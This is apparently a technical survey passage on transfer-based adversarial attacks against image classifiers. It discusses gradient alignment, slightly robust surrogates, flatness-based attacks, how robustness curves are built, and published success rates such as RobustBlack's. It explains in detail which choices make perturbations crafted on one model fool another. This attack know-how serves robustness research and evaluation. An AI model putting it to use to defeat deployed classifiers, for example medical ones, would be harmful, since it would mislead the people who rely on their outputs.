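Transferred attacks can work even on targets that have no useful gradient. Demontis and colleagues attacked random forests, which combine many decision trees, with images crafted on other models. One tree separated the digits 8 and 9 by checking whether a certain pixel exceeded about 0.5 out of 255. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to about 7, which changed the tree's output. The linear formula would have predicted no effect, because the tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

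### Misaligned gradients and rough surfaces

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900. They used linear models, support vector machines and small neural networks, with a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each. Surrogate-target pairs with better-aligned gradients had more similar adversarial perturbations. Alignment also correlated with the ratio between the errors caused by the transfer and white-box attacks, as the derivation predicts. That comparison limited perturbations to an ℓ2 distance equivalent to changing every pixel by about 9 out of 255.

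This evidence directly supports the first-order account, but it comes from an easy two-class problem with small models. The alignment was also an average over unaltered images, so it is weak evidence of what happens further along a large perturbation. A real attacker cannot use the alignment to choose a surrogate, because computing it requires the target's gradient.

One possible cause of poor alignment is a rough loss surface on the surrogate. An attack can climb a small local peak that exists only because of the particular images in the surrogate's training set. To measure this, Demontis and colleagues retrained each surrogate on ten different training sets and recorded how much its loss varied at the same image. Attacks transferred less well from surrogates whose losses varied more. Strongly regularised surrogates did better on average, even with only 20% of the training data. *Enhancing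 Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) credits Wu and colleagues (2018) with the similar finding that local roughness in the loss harms transfer.

A smoother surrogate loss does not guarantee better transfer. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-10 surrogates with label smoothing, which teaches a model to give the correct label a probability below 1. This made the loss smoother but cut the success rate on a VGG-16 target at ε = 8 from 71.4% to 44.8%. They count a transfer as successful only if both models label the clean image correctly and both mislabel the altered one. Label smoothing also lowered gradient similarity, which would explain the drop in success.

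### Overfitting the surrogate

An iterative attack may also fail because it fits the surrogate too closely. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits the target's loss on an adversarial image into the surrogate's loss and the change in loss from surrogate to target. Further steps can raise the surrogate's loss while making that change more negative. If the surrogate's loss rises from 5 to 15 while the change goes from −3 to −14, the target's loss falls from 2 to 1.

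I-FGSM fits this description, since it succeeded on 99.6% of images on its surrogate but 7.5% on a vision transformer, and one-step FGSM transferred better to the same transformer. However, running more steps does not necessarily reduce transfer. Fan and colleagues compared 10 and 20 steps at ε = 16 for a range of attacks and found that performance generally differed by less than 1%.

According to Demontis and colleagues, images that a surrogate mislabels with high confidence tend to transfer better than images that have only just crossed its decision boundary, so stopping an attack at the surrogate's first mistake does not solve the problem. Transfer seems to fail because of the direction in which the attack moves the image, rather than how far it moves it. Momentum and random transformations can help because they average out directions that work only at one point on one model.

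### Shared directions and shared features

Two models may each be vulnerable in many directions but share only some of them. Demontis and colleagues credit Tramèr and colleagues (2017), among others, with observing that different models may learn intersecting decision boundaries, in both adversarial and ordinary directions, and that adversarial examples transfer better when they do. Suppose 20 directions fool the surrogate and 4 of them also fool the target. An attack that finds one of the 20 at random will fool the target only a fifth of the time, even though it always fools the surrogate.

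This would explain why an ensemble of surrogates helps. The idea describes the same mismatch as gradient alignment, but over many directions instead of one. It does not explain why models share some directions and not others.

An adversarial example may fail because the target and the surrogate have learned different features, which are patterns in the image that a network responds to. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) call a feature non-robust if a small perturbation can easily change it. The two networks may rely on different non-robust features even if they classify clean images equally well. An attack that alters the surrogate's features then leaves the target's mostly intact.

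Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this idea by altering images to produce chosen responses in the surrogate's penultimate layer, the one before the layer that assigns a label. They then checked whether the target's penultimate layer responded in the same way. The responses transferred little from ordinary surrogates, but much more from surrogates that had received mild adversarial training.

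They conclude that ordinary networks have few features in common. That cannot be true of every pair, because targeted images from their ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 77.9% of the time on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. Adversarial training also changes which features a network uses and smooths its loss, so either effect could explain the better transfer.

### Architecture and preprocessing

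Convolutional networks and vision transformers process images very differently, which should make transfer between them poor, and the evidence partly supports this. Springer and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50, which is convolutional, to create targeted adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16. The convolutional VGG-16 gave the attacker's chosen label to 40.0% of these images, compared with 3.9% for ViT and 0.4% for CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text.

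Architectural similarity between the surrogate and the target does not reliably predict transfer. Adversarial images that succeeded 77.9% of the time on DenseNet-121 succeeded only 15.3% of the time on the second version of ResNet-50. Mild adversarial training of the surrogate raised the success rate on ViT to 33.4% without changing the surrogate's architecture, so much of the original gap must have come from how the surrogate was trained.

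Preprocessing can remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Suppose the target shrinks the image by averaging each block of four neighbouring pixels. A perturbation that changes the four pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8 averages to zero, while one with the same ε that changes all four by +8 raises the average by 8.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes a related problem. If a surrogate is sensitive to too many pixels, the attack may depend on pixels that the target smooths, ignores or cleans up with a purifier, a generative model meant to remove adversarial noise. Preprocessing does not explain every failure, because transfer also varies widely among undefended targets that do little more than resize the image.

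### Why targeted attacks fail more often

An untargeted attack succeeds if it reaches any wrong label, so its threshold is the smallest budget that reaches one. Suppose that, on one image, a perturbation needs a budget of 10 to reach the nearest wrong label and 60 to reach the label the attacker wants. An untargeted attack then succeeds at ε = 16, while a targeted one fails even at ε = 32. The attacker's chosen label usually starts with a lower score than the nearest wrong label. The surrogate's gradient must also point towards the chosen label on the target model, which is a stricter condition than pointing away from the correct one.

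On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, targeted attacks transfer far less often than untargeted ones. Fan and colleagues crafted images on ResNet-50 with MI-FGSM at ε = 16. DenseNet-121 mislabelled 87.9% of the untargeted images, a figure that includes mistakes it would make without an attack, but gave the chosen label to only 4.2% of the targeted ones. On ViT the rates were 43.1% and 0.0%. The difference was smaller in tests by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where each image has only nine wrong labels. At ε = 8, untargeted images crafted on an ordinary surrogate fooled a ResNet-50 target 79.9% of the time, and targeted ones succeeded 39.4% of the time.

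A targeted attack may fail partly because of its loss function, not only because the surrogate and target models differ. The usual cross-entropy loss can barely improve once the surrogate gives the chosen label nearly all the probability. Springer and colleagues instead maximised the label's raw score, which can keep rising. With the same ordinary surrogate, this increased targeted success on VGG-16 from 9.6% to 40.0%.

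### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer and colleagues used ResNet-50 surrogates with different amounts of adversarial training. The training budgets were ℓ2 distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.1 spread evenly over an image changes each value by less than 0.1 out of 255, and a distance of 1 changes each value by about 0.7. Every attack used a budget of ε = 16 and ran for 300 steps. The table gives targeted success rates over all 1,000 images for attacks using the raw-score loss.

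| Surrogate's training budget (ℓ2) | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A trace of robustness nearly doubled success on VGG-16. More of it reduced success on the convolutional targets but continued to help on the transformers. Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network still responds to the non-robust features that ordinary targets use, but depends less on the few that are peculiar to itself. With stronger training it starts to ignore non-robust features altogether, and the attack then leaves them unaltered. (Against adversarially trained targets, success kept rising with the surrogate's robustness.)

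Zhang and colleagues explain the same rise and fall without referring to features. They measured smoothness by the greatest curvature of the loss around each image, and gradient similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. As the training budget grew, curvature dropped steeply and then levelled off, while similarity declined steadily. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity at first, but not after curvature levels off, because similarity keeps falling.

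They also derive a lower bound on the probability of transfer that rises with both smoothness and similarity. The bound uses the similarity at the worst image in the distribution, so the guarantee may be very weak. Their measurements are stronger evidence. These are some of their untargeted success rates for ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

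| Target | Surrogate | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 42.3% | 71.4% | 90.6% |
| | adversarially trained | 50.3% | 82.7% | 95.8% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 70.7% | 93.0% | 98.6% |
| | adversarially trained | 65.3% | 92.2% | 98.6% |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNette | ordinary | 7.6% | 18.3% | 49.3% |
| | adversarially trained | 15.3% | 59.3% | 97.5% |

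On DenseNet-121, the trained surrogate did worse than the ordinary one at ε = 4 and caught up as the budget grew. The pattern was clearer for a surrogate trained with a direct penalty on the size of its gradients, which scored 63.7% at ε = 4, below the ordinary surrogate, and 96.9% at ε = 8, above it. Under the first-order account, a plausible reason is that a small perturbation depends mostly on gradient alignment at the original image, while a larger one also needs a direction that remains useful further away. A smoother surrogate is more likely to provide such a direction.

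Zhang and colleagues suspect that similarity falls because adversarial training uses images unlike those the target was trained on. They tested this by altering the surrogate's training data in other ways. CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, lowered similarity, and strong CutMix reduced success on VGG-16 at ε = 8 from 71.4% to 15.7%. Mild use of Cutout, which blanks out part of each picture, left success almost unchanged at 71.9%. The best surrogates combined a penalty on input sensitivity with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Attacks using this combination succeeded 70.1% of the time on VGG-16 at ε = 4, compared with 42.3% for the ordinary surrogate.

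A later test found no such benefit from robustness. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, and compares how well attacks crafted on them transfer. The correlations between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the paper concludes that a surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor. But all of these models had defences, so the comparison omits the step from no robustness to slight robustness, where Springer and colleagues saw the largest gains. The correlation can also be near zero if transfer rises and then falls as robustness increases.

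### The dispute over flatness

Smoothness in these studies is a property of the surrogate, whereas many recent attacks look for flat adversarial images, around which the surrogate's loss stays high in every direction. The intuition is that the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's, so an image in a broad region of high loss is more likely to keep a high loss on the target than one at a narrow peak. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reports better transfer from such images but notes that the link lacked a theoretical analysis.

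Fan and colleagues conclude that an adversarial image may not transfer to the target even when the surrogate's loss is flat around it. They derive an upper limit on how much the loss can change between surrogate and target. The limit has three parts: the difference between the models around the clean image, the slope of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial image, and the rate at which that slope changes. The slope can be small at the adversarial image, making the loss look flat, but change rapidly nearby. They illustrate this with the function sin(x²), where the point with the smallest slope is not the point that minimises the slope and its rate of change together.

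Their attack, TPA, penalises the slope at random points around the adversarial image, which indirectly lowers the slope at the image itself. At ε = 16, with ResNet-50 as surrogate, ViT mislabelled 93.5% of TPA's images and 62.6% of those from RAP, an earlier attack based on flatness. This is good evidence that TPA works, but it is only weak evidence against flatness, because a region with small slopes throughout is flat in the ordinary sense. The disagreement is largely about whether to measure flatness at a point or over a region.

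The theory assumes a small perturbation, but its bound multiplies several terms by the squared length of the perturbation, which can reach about 590 at ε = 16 for a typical ImageNet image with pixels on a 0-to-1 scale. Fan and colleagues also argue that the surrogate need only make predictions close to the target's on clean images, since models with similar outputs should have similar gradients. However, similar outputs do not guarantee similar gradients. For example, the function 0.01 · sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope reaches 10.

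*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves another bound and presents it as a justification for flatness. That bound also contains a term for the discrepancy between the models, and the paper's attack chooses a diverse set of surrogates. Under both theories, therefore, a flat image can still fail when the surrogate differs too much from the target.

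### The target's training settings

The defender also influences alignment, sometimes by accident. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (AAAI 2026) varies ordinary training settings and attacks the resulting models at ε = 8. The transfer attacker perturbs 1,000 random test images using ten surrogates of various architectures, all trained with default settings. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step, had a large effect. In the table, "kept" is the share of images whose label the attack did not change, whether or not that label was correct.

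| Learning rate | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Kept under transfer attack | Kept under query attack | ImageNet: clean accuracy | Kept under transfer attack | Kept under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% | 69% | 11% | 34% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | 65% | 14% | 30% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | 47% | 20% | 12% |

On CIFAR-10, a further reduction to 0.0001 raised the share kept under the transfer attack to 48%, with clean accuracy at 83%. The trade-off was much worse on ImageNet, where a 9-point gain came with a 22-point drop in clean accuracy. Less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and larger batches also improved resistance to transfer attacks. Resistance to query attacks generally fell as resistance to transfer attacks rose.

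The study's explanation is that a low learning rate leaves the target less smooth and its gradients less similar to the surrogates'. Demontis and colleagues found that smoother, more strongly regularised targets were harder to attack. Both can be true under the threshold formula, because a rougher target may have a larger gradient, which lowers the threshold, and a smaller alignment, which raises it. A query attacker does not depend on a surrogate, so they benefit from the larger gradient and are unaffected by the smaller alignment.

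The study's mathematical argument is less convincing than its measurements. In its formula for an upper bound on transfer, more curvature raises the bound if everything else stays the same. The study claims that the bound falls as the target becomes less smooth, but this can happen only if gradient similarity also falls.

Differences in training data had a stronger effect than the learning rate. When seven CIFAR-10 networks each trained on the full training set at the default rate of 0.1, the ensemble's predicted label stayed the same on 0% of the attacked images. When each network trained on a separate part of the data, the label stayed the same on 63%, but clean accuracy was 86% instead of 96%. An attacker might recover some of the lost alignment by training surrogates on similarly divided data or at a lower learning rate.

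## How a robustness curve is built and read

A robustness curve plots the attack success rate, or the accuracy the target has left, against the perturbation budget. Each image has a threshold budget, the smallest ε at which the attack makes the target mislabel it. The success rate at a given ε is therefore the share of images whose thresholds are no larger than ε. For N images with thresholds t₁ to t_N:

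S(ε) = (number of images with tᵢ ≤ ε) / N

The curve is a cumulative distribution of the images' thresholds. An image that the target labels correctly at every budget has no threshold, so it counts in N but never in the numerator.

### Ten images

Suppose a target labels ten clean images correctly, and an attack has thresholds of 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 14, 20, 28 and 50 on nine of them and no threshold on the tenth.

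| ε | Thresholds at or below ε | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2, 3 | 20% |
| 8 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 40% |
| 16 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 14 | 60% |
| 32 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 14, 20, 28 | 80% |

This curve starts at zero because the target classified all ten unperturbed images correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines one curve that counts every wrong label, which starts at the clean error rate, and another that counts only changes of label, which starts at zero. If the sample also contained two images that the target already mislabelled, a curve counting every wrong label would start at 17% and rise to 33%, 50%, 67% and 83% at the four budgets, even though the attack would be no stronger.

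The curve is steep where many thresholds lie close together. Success rises by 5 percentage points per unit of ε between ε = 4 and 8, but by only 1.25 between 16 and 32. But on a chart that spaces 4, 8, 16 and 32 evenly, the same results form a straight line, because each doubling adds 20 points. A reader should check the axis before concluding that larger budgets bring diminishing returns.

The curve here reaches its ceiling of 90% only at ε = 50. The ceiling is below 100% because one image has no threshold, which can happen when the surrogate's gradient points in the wrong direction for the target. Success reaches only 80% at the four usual budgets, so testing at those budgets alone does not reveal the ceiling.

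The four points also don't show how the success rate changes between them. A second attack with thresholds of 1, 1, 5, 5, 9, 9, 17, 17, none and none would give the same 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. It succeeds on 20% of images from ε = 1 and reaches its maximum of 80% at ε = 17. A third attack, with thresholds of 4, 4, 8, 8, 16, 16, 32, 32, none and none, fits the same four points but succeeds on no images below ε = 4. At ε = 15, the second attack succeeds on 60% of images and the third on 40%.

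### Rerunning the attack or searching for the threshold

The simplest way to build the curve is to run a separate attack at each chosen ε and record the success rate. With four values of ε and ten steps per attack, this takes 40 gradient computations per image and yields four points on the curve.

In their 2019 benchmark, Dong and colleagues instead find each image's threshold by binary search. For the image with a threshold of 7, the search runs between 0 and 32. The attack succeeds at 16 and 8, fails at 4 and 6, and then succeeds at 7, so the threshold is between 6 and 7. These five attacks of ten steps each need 50 gradient computations, only slightly more than the four-point version. Sorting the thresholds of all the images then gives the whole curve up to 32.

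For one-step FGSM, Dong and colleagues run a line search over perturbation budgets ε, then a binary search. For iterative attacks, they set the step size to 0.15ε at each ε tested in the search, with 10 iterations for transfer attacks and 20 for white-box attacks. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of search for white-box attacks on 55 ImageNet models. For transfer attacks, it shows a grid of surrogate and target pairs instead of curves.

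*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) builds the curve a third way. It fixes one direction for each image, computed on the surrogate, and lengthens the perturbation along it until the target misclassifies the image. This saves computation, but it measures how far the attacker must go in a single direction, whereas binary search over ε lets an iterative attack choose a new direction at each budget. The method also measures distortion over the whole image rather than by the largest pixel change, so its curves use a different axis from those for ε.

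Both kinds of search need the target's output after each trial. This is harmless in a benchmark, because the researcher uses the outputs only to measure the threshold. A real transfer attacker does not have these outputs and would probably use the whole permitted perturbation budget on one image. Rerunning the attack measures how often this approach succeeds, whereas the search looks for a smaller budget that would have been enough. The two methods agree only if an image that fools the target at one ε also does so at every larger ε.

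### When a larger budget undoes an error

If the best possible attack succeeds at one perturbation budget, it also succeeds at every larger one. But a real attack crafts a different image at each budget, and the new image may fail where the old one succeeded.

Suppose an attack succeeds on one image from ε = 5 to 12 and fails at every other budget. Rerunning it at 4, 8, 16 and 32 gives one success, at 8. A binary search between 0 and 32 starts at 16, where the attack fails, and moves upwards, so it never tests the budgets that work and finds no threshold. Testing a series of budgets first, as Dong and colleagues do for FGSM, makes this mistake less likely.

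Such reversals do happen in white-box tests. In their 2017 paper on momentum, Dong and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 40 on an undefended Inception v3. The iterative attacks soon reached 100% success, but FGSM's success fell at large budgets, as it did in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues. Defended models can also show a reversal. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports on a network trained on FGSM images at ε = 8. After the thirteenth pass through the data, the network abruptly overfitted to that attack, and small perturbations in the FGSM direction then worked better than large ones. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the result as a distorted decision boundary, where the model looks robust at the full budget but fails below it.

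*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers of ballot images, reports a more extreme case. Under a variant of PGD using the cross-entropy loss, a VGG-16 network had 0% accuracy at ε = 64 but 45.3% at ε = 255, where the attacker can replace the entire image. With a different loss function, accuracy never rose with ε on any of the models, so the increase was due to a flaw in the attack.

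None of this establishes how often reversals occur when images transfer. In the 2017 tests, success on a separate ResNet-152 target grew roughly in proportion to ε for FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, with MI-FGSM growing fastest. But a rising average can hide reversals in individual images. Among 1,000 images, 50 could return to their correct labels between ε = 8 and 16 while 250 others became errors, and the success rate would still rise by 20 points. A researcher can count reversals by recording the label the target assigns to each image at every ε.

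One way to keep the curve from falling as ε grows is to count an image as a success at ε if the attack succeeded at any tested budget up to ε. But this gives the attacker several attempts per image, and a transfer attacker who submits one copy cannot know which budget to choose.

### Letting the step grow with ε

A curve can also flatten because the attack stops using the larger budget, as it does beyond ε = 10 with ten steps of size 1. The ten images above show the effect, if each threshold depends only on how far the pixels can move:

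| Ten steps of size | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.15ε | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The apparent 50% ceiling in the first row is not real. The error in the second row is harder to spot because only the last point is too low. With the rule used by Dong and colleagues, the step grows from 0.6 at ε = 4 to 4.8 at ε = 32, so seven steps in the same direction always reach the limit.

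The 2017 paper kept the step at 1 and increased the number of iterations in proportion to ε. This also avoids the false ceiling, but the curve then mixes the effect of a larger budget with that of more optimisation. The extra iterations probably explain little of the rise in transfer, since Fan and colleagues found that doubling the number of iterations made little difference.

Even with large enough steps, I-FGSM may leave many pixels close to their original values. Recording the average change per pixel as well as the largest change would show whether this happened.

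### Crossing curves

In the 2019 benchmark, Dong and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks that both had adversarial training at ε = 8. One used standard PGD training. The other used TRADES, a variant that separately penalises changes in the prediction when the image changes slightly. These are the results under white-box I-FGSM, with thresholds converted to pixel units:

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 8 | Median threshold |
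|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 7.7 |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 9.4 |

TRADES looks better than PGD training on both of the usual summaries of robustness. In the white-box curves, PGD training starts above TRADES because it has higher clean accuracy. Its curve is below the TRADES curve at ε = 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale (about 13 out of 255) and above it again at ε = 0.15 (about 38 out of 255).

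Curves also cross within the range of budgets that researchers normally use. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested four defended networks on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network had the lowest error rate at ε = 1 (38%) and the highest at ε = 8 (92%). The error rate of a network trained with a "robust loss" rose from 43% to 73%. These were small networks, but Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal between two versions of ResNet-152 on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack at ε = 4, the version trained for ε = 4 kept 46.7% accuracy and the one trained for ε = 16 kept 41.0%. At ε = 8, the version trained for ε = 16 was more accurate. Liu and colleagues also blame different budgets for a published disagreement over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks.

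Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two sets of perturbation budgets with no value in common, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. Testing at a few more budgets therefore cannot guarantee a ranking at the budgets in between, although real networks may not switch ranks as often as the constructed classifiers.

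Testing at one ε also lets developers optimise for that value. On two datasets of small greyscale images, Risse and colleagues found that the curves of networks trained for a particular budget changed slope at about that budget. This could mean that training had pushed the decision boundary just beyond the tested distance and had little effect at larger distances.

If an application limits the attacker to ε = 8, accuracy at 8 is the figure that matters, and a crossing at 38 is irrelevant. But few studies have such a reason for choosing a particular budget. Risse and colleagues knew of no published justification for the customary budgets, and of the 22 robustness papers they surveyed from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at only one budget. The curve shows whether a ranking depends on the choice of budget.

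### Flat curves in medical imaging

Success usually rises with the budget. *BlackboxBench* (2023) found a clear rise for every transfer attack it tested. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report almost no rise at all. They attacked four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays, crafting images on one model and testing them on the others in the same family. These are the ranges of average success from ε = 2 to ε = 32:

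| Models | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 93.1–94.1% | 75.5–79.0% |
| Vision transformers | 99.5–100.0% | 91.4–92.8% |

Across 3,500 combinations of dataset, budget, models and attack, Curl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.03 between attack success and overall perturbation size, and they concluded that the two are "decoupled".

The correlation is weak evidence because it pools very different cases. Suppose success rises steadily from 50% to 54% on one dataset and from 95% to 99% on another as the perturbation grows. The correlation is perfect within each dataset but only about 0.06 across both, because the gap between the datasets is much larger than the rise within each. The flat curves are stronger evidence.

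Early saturation could account for the white-box results, because undefended networks often fail at tiny budgets. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-56 that Dong and colleagues tested, the median threshold under white-box I-FGSM was about 0.5. For the transfer results, saturation would require an unusual distribution of thresholds on the convolutional networks: about three quarters of the images at 2 or less, fewer than 4% between 2 and 32, and a fifth above 32. By comparison, the median threshold for transferred I-FGSM images on the same ResNet-56 was about 12.5. Medical images may well be easier to attack than photographs, but that would not explain why so few thresholds fall between 2 and 32.

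The iterative attacks may have left some of their budget unused. Curl and colleagues ran them for ten steps but do not give the step size, so pixels may have changed by much less than 32. Unused budget cannot explain the flat stretch between 2 and 8, where ten steps of size 1 would have been enough. It also does not apply to FGSM, which uses the whole budget in one step and whose average transfer success was in the same narrow band as that of the iterative attacks. FGSM's curve could have risen by at most about 25 points on the convolutional networks and 10 on the transformers, unless success fell for some of the other six attacks.

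Errors on clean images are a much better explanation. Curl and colleagues count every wrong label after the attack as a success, and they report no accuracy at ε = 0. They also used the models with their ImageNet weights "without fine-tuning", so the networks were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes but not on the medical labels. Random guessing is wrong 89% of the time with nine tissue types, 86% with seven kinds of skin lesion and 80% with five retinal classes. Those rates are close to the transfer success rates the study reports.

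Other results fit this explanation. Six of the seven attacks had average transfer success between 80.5% and 81.4%, although FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM usually differ a good deal on ImageNet. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, attacks clustered in the same way on the adversarially trained model, where ordinary mistakes probably made up most of the score. The seventh attack, the ensemble, reached 92.3%. It combines gradients from all the surrogates in a family, and the targets come from that same family, so it seems to have used the target's own gradient.

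The choice of surrogate also made hardly any difference to the error rate. ResNet-50 mislabelled 72.0% to 73.5% of the transferred images whichever network the attacker used, and Inception v3 mislabelled 81.2% to 82.4%. If the attack were causing most of the errors, a better-matched surrogate should have caused noticeably more of them. The rates instead depended mostly on the target, as they would if each target were making its own ordinary mistakes.

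The transformers mislabelled 100% of the chest X-rays in both white-box and transfer tests, averaged over all budgets, including ε = 2. Perfect transfer at such small budgets would be remarkable, but the result would be trivial if the transformers had mislabelled every X-ray before any perturbation was added. Curl and colleagues attribute the unusual X-ray results to the possibility of several diagnoses per image, but they do not explain how they scored a partly correct prediction.

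A high clean error rate could make a normally rising curve look almost flat. Suppose the convolutional networks mislabelled 75% of the clean images and that those images stayed wrong under attack. Total success of 75.5% at ε = 2 and 79.0% at ε = 32 would then mean that the attack succeeded on 2% and 16% of the images the networks had classified correctly. For the transformers, a clean error rate of 91% would give a range of about 4% to 20%. These clean error rates are assumptions, and running the seven models on the unaltered images would measure the actual rates. If the error at ε = 0 turned out to be low, the steep part of the curve would have to lie between ε = 0 and ε = 2, and tests at ε = 0.5 and 1 could find it.

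## Success from ε = 4 to ε = 32 on undefended targets

The almost flat curves that Curl and colleagues report for medical imaging are unusual. On ordinary photo classifiers, transfer success usually rises substantially as the budget grows, but the budget at which it rises depends on the pair of models. A strong attack already succeeds on most images at ε = 4 if the surrogate closely resembles the target, but success may still be low at ε = 16 if the two models differ a lot.

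### A surrogate that resembles the target

RobustBlack, which Djilani and colleagues first posted in December 2024 and later revised, gives results at three perturbation budgets for the same surrogate and target. The surrogate is WideResNet-50-2, a version of ResNet-50 with wider layers, and the target is ResNet-50. Neither was adversarially trained. The attacks are untargeted and use the same 5,000 ImageNet validation images as RobustBench. The success rate is the percentage of all 5,000 images for which the target's label changes.

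Most of the attacks take ten steps of size 2 with momentum, and differ in how they compute the gradient. DI-FGSM uses randomly resized and padded copies of the image. TI-FGSM blurs the gradient so that the perturbation still works if the image shifts slightly. VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM adjust each gradient using gradients at neighbouring points, and Admix blends small amounts of other pictures into the image. Ghost randomly alters the surrogate's skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer, to imitate a set of different surrogates. For LGV, the attacker trains the surrogate for five more passes at a high learning rate and saves 40 versions along the way. Unlike the others, UAP adds the same perturbation to every image.

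| Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 16, five times the iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8% | 77.3% | 88.8% | 93.8% |
| DI-FGSM | 71.3% | 87.1% | 94.6% | 99.2% |
| TI-FGSM | 43.6% | 66.4% | 83.5% | 93.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.8% | 87.6% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| VNI-FGSM | 68.0% | 90.1% | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| Admix | 77.9% | 93.0% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| Ghost | 64.5% | 83.9% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
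| LGV | 90.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| UAP | 8.9% | 25.7% | 70.8% | 72.4% |

The main text of RobustBlack presents the results for extra iterations without naming a budget. The appendix gives it as ε = 16, and the figures for the standard number of iterations match the ε = 16 results except for UAP, which differs by less than 0.1 points. Another table lists Admix at 99.95% for ε = 4, which is probably a mistake, since the same attack reached only 93.0% at ε = 8.

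Under MI-FGSM, 42% of images kept their original label at ε = 4, 23% at ε = 8 and 11% at ε = 16, so each doubling of the budget roughly halved the share. Each doubling cut the share to about a third under VNI-FGSM (32%, 10%, 3%) and about a fifth under LGV (10%, 2%, 0.3%). If the halving continued, about 5% or 6% of images would keep their label under MI-FGSM at ε = 32. Testing this would require larger steps or more of them, because ten steps of size 2 can change a pixel value by at most 20.

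UAP's success rate rose only 17 points between ε = 4 and 8 but 45 points between 8 and 16. UAP uses one perturbation for all images, which cannot closely follow the gradient of any particular image, so its alignment is low and most images have high thresholds. Its success rate therefore still rises steeply at budgets where the other attacks already fool nearly every image they can.

Success rates also differ more between attacks at small budgets. At ε = 16, six of the nine attacks succeed between 94% and 100% of the time, while at ε = 4 the same six range from 64.5% to 90.1%. DI-FGSM beats both VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM at ε = 4 but loses to both at ε = 8 and ε = 16. Results at ε = 16 alone, on a target this close to the surrogate, may therefore be a poor guide to which attack would work best at a smaller ε.

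The fixed step size and the number of iterations both affect how these figures compare across budgets. At ε = 4, a pixel value reaches its limit in two steps, but at ε = 16 it needs eight of the ten steps to go in the same direction. The attacks therefore probably use a smaller share of the larger budget, and the table may understate the growth in success from ε = 4 to ε = 16. Consistent with this, doubling the iterations at ε = 16 raised the success rate of TI-FGSM by 5.8 points and that of MI-FGSM by 2.8, a larger effect than Fan and colleagues generally found.

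Second, the table's success rates are based on changed labels and include images that ResNet-50 mislabeled before the attack. Its margin on those images is probably small, so their labels should change easily. The success rate on images it originally classified correctly may therefore be somewhat lower than the table suggests, especially at ε = 4.

Even a modest change of surrogate affects success at the smallest budget, ε = 4. When Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks using WideResNet-101-2, a deeper relative of the first surrogate, LGV's success rate fell only from 90.1% to 87.4%, but MI-FGSM's fell from 57.8% to 51.6%, Admix's from 77.9% to 64.8% and Ghost's from 64.5% to 49.4%.

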